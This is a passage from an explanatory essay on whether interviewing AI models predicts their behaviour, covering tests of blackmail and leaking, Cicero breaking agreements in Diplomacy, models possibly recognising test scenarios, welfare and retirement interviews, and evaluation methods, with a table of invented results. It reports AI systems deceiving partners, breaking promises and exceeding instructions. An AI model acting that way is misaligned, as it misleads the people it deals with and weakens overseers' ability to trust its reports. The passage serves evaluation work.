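Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, the strongest models in Blandfort and Pawar's study, never chose blackmail, leaking or letting someone die in 24 conditions with 20 attempts each. If those 480 attempts were typical of real use, the average rate of such choices would probably be below about 0.6%. But the scenarios are public and deliberately extreme, and Blandfort and Pawar had no way to tell a safe model from one that had recognised the scenarios.

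After release, the model also works under conditions the interview may not have covered. A business that builds a product on the model writes its own instructions and may connect it to email, payments or company files. The developer may replace the model with an updated version under the same name. Small changes can matter. Claude Sonnet 5 answered a question about forbidden tools with reasoning switched on but refused it with reasoning off. The interviewer should record the exact version, settings and instructions, and treat the answers as out of date when any of these change.

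### Promises in games

A promise from a model raises a further difficulty, because a model usually starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. If a model makes a promise to an interviewer on Monday, the copy that handles a customer's request on Friday won't know about it unless someone includes it in the instructions. Vanberg's students in Jena, by contrast, knew that someone had made a promise to their new partner.

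Games avoid this difficulty when the promise and the later choice happen in the same session. In the board game Diplomacy, players negotiate in private and don't have to keep their agreements. In 2022, Meta built Cicero, an AI system that played the game well against people. Its designers tried to make it honest by basing its messages on the moves it was planning at the time.

Cicero still broke agreements. Park and colleagues, in *AI deception* (2024), describe a game in which it agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, promised to support England if anyone moved there, and then told Germany that it was ready to attack. A system that recalculates its best move every turn can also break a promise without having lied at first, since it may drop a plan it described accurately one turn earlier. These examples come from selected games, so they don't show how often Cicero broke its word.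 Cicero was also built only to play Diplomacy, and the rate might be quite different for a general chatbot.

Games without promises allow a broader comparison of what models say with what they do. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) first measured models' preferences with direct questions, then had them play three social dilemmas, a family of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma. With no special instructions, the models' answers suggested more concern for others and the environment than their play did. Their choices in one game were useful for predicting their choices in another.

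An evaluator could test promise-keeping directly by repeating the Santa Barbara experiment on models instead of students, both with and without messages. The evaluator should also delete the message from some models' records before they choose whether to roll the die. If those models roll as often as the ones whose records still contain the promise, the promise isn't what makes them roll.

### Interviews before release and retirement

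Developers have begun to interview models for reasons other than predicting their behaviour. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had an outside organisation, Eleos AI Research, interview the model about its possible welfare. In its own account, *Why model self-reports are insufficient—and why we studied them anyway*, Eleos warned that such answers depend heavily on how the interviewer frames the question, but saw value in starting to collect them before anyone knows how far to trust them.

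In November 2025, Anthropic committed to interviewing models before it retires them. It said it would ask each model about its development and use and document any preferences about how the company should build and deploy later models, but it did not commit to acting on those preferences. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its retirement. Its answers included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to a particular model.

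A welfare interview can serve its purpose even if it doesn't predict what the model will do. If there is some chance that a model has interests, asking about them takes little effort, and a consistent record lets researchers compare models over time. Developers and researchers should not use that record as evidence of safety, because a model's stated preference for honesty is the same kind of self-report as its denial that it would misuse a tool.

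Safety teams can also use interviews to find behaviors to test. If a model describes an unusual way around a restriction, the team can build a test for it, and the idea is useful whether or not the model would ever try it. Pressing a model to confess is less productive. When Blandfort and Pawar worded questions to draw out more admissions, they got them, but the models' answers usually became worse indicators of where the behavior occurred.

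### How to question a model

An evaluator who can test only some situations in depth could use a model's answers to help choose them. For example, a developer that plans to use a model for coding, customer service, payments and research might want to know where it is most likely to exceed its instructions. If the developer asks the model for the likelihood as a percentage in each case, it will probably answer zero for all four.

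The evaluator should instead describe two of the situations and ask in which one the model is more likely to exceed its instructions. Four situations make six pairs, and asking about each pair in both orders shows whether the model favours the first option. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, paired comparisons did better than direct questions (0.22 against 0.04). They also gave some information about forbidden tools, where direct questions had produced only denials.

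The evaluator should then ask the same questions about capable AI agents in general. If the model ranks payments as the riskiest case both times, it has given a general prediction about AI systems, which may be right but isn't specific to this model. If the two rankings differ, the evaluator shouldn't assume that the difference reveals something about this model, because in Blandfort and Pawar's data such differences didn't predict where a model would behave differently from other models. Test results from an earlier version or a similar model are probably a better starting point than either ranking.

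With a correlation of 0.22, the model would rank two situations in the wrong order about 43% of the time. The evaluator can use the ranking to decide which situations get extra tests, but not to leave any untested.

Watching what a model does is better than asking it only if the test closely resembles the real setting. Blandfort and Pawar questioned the models and also watched how they behaved in new scenarios, which another model wrote from a description of each test. Behavior in these scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with behavior in the real tests, although the correlation was 0.56 for blackmail and the other extreme scenarios. The evaluator should therefore test the version that the developer will release, with the instructions and tools that customers will use, and keep checking a sample of real use afterwards.

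It helps to write down the answers before the tests begin. In the invented results below, the evaluator ran each situation 300 times.

| Situation | Model's estimate for itself | Its estimate for AI agents in general | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 10% | 9% |
| Customer service | 0% | 5% | 1% |
| Payments | 0% | 20% | 4% |
| Research | 0% | 5% | 6% |

The model's estimates for itself are useless here. Its estimates for agents in general are too high overall, but they correctly rank coding above customer service. They also rank payments as the most dangerous, although the observed rate for coding was more than twice that for payments. An evaluator who had tested only payments would have missed the higher rate in coding.

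A legislator or customer usually can't run such tests but can ask the developer for this table. If the developer offers only an interview transcript, they can ask which of the model's answers the developer tested, on which version, and how often the model did what it had said it would not do.
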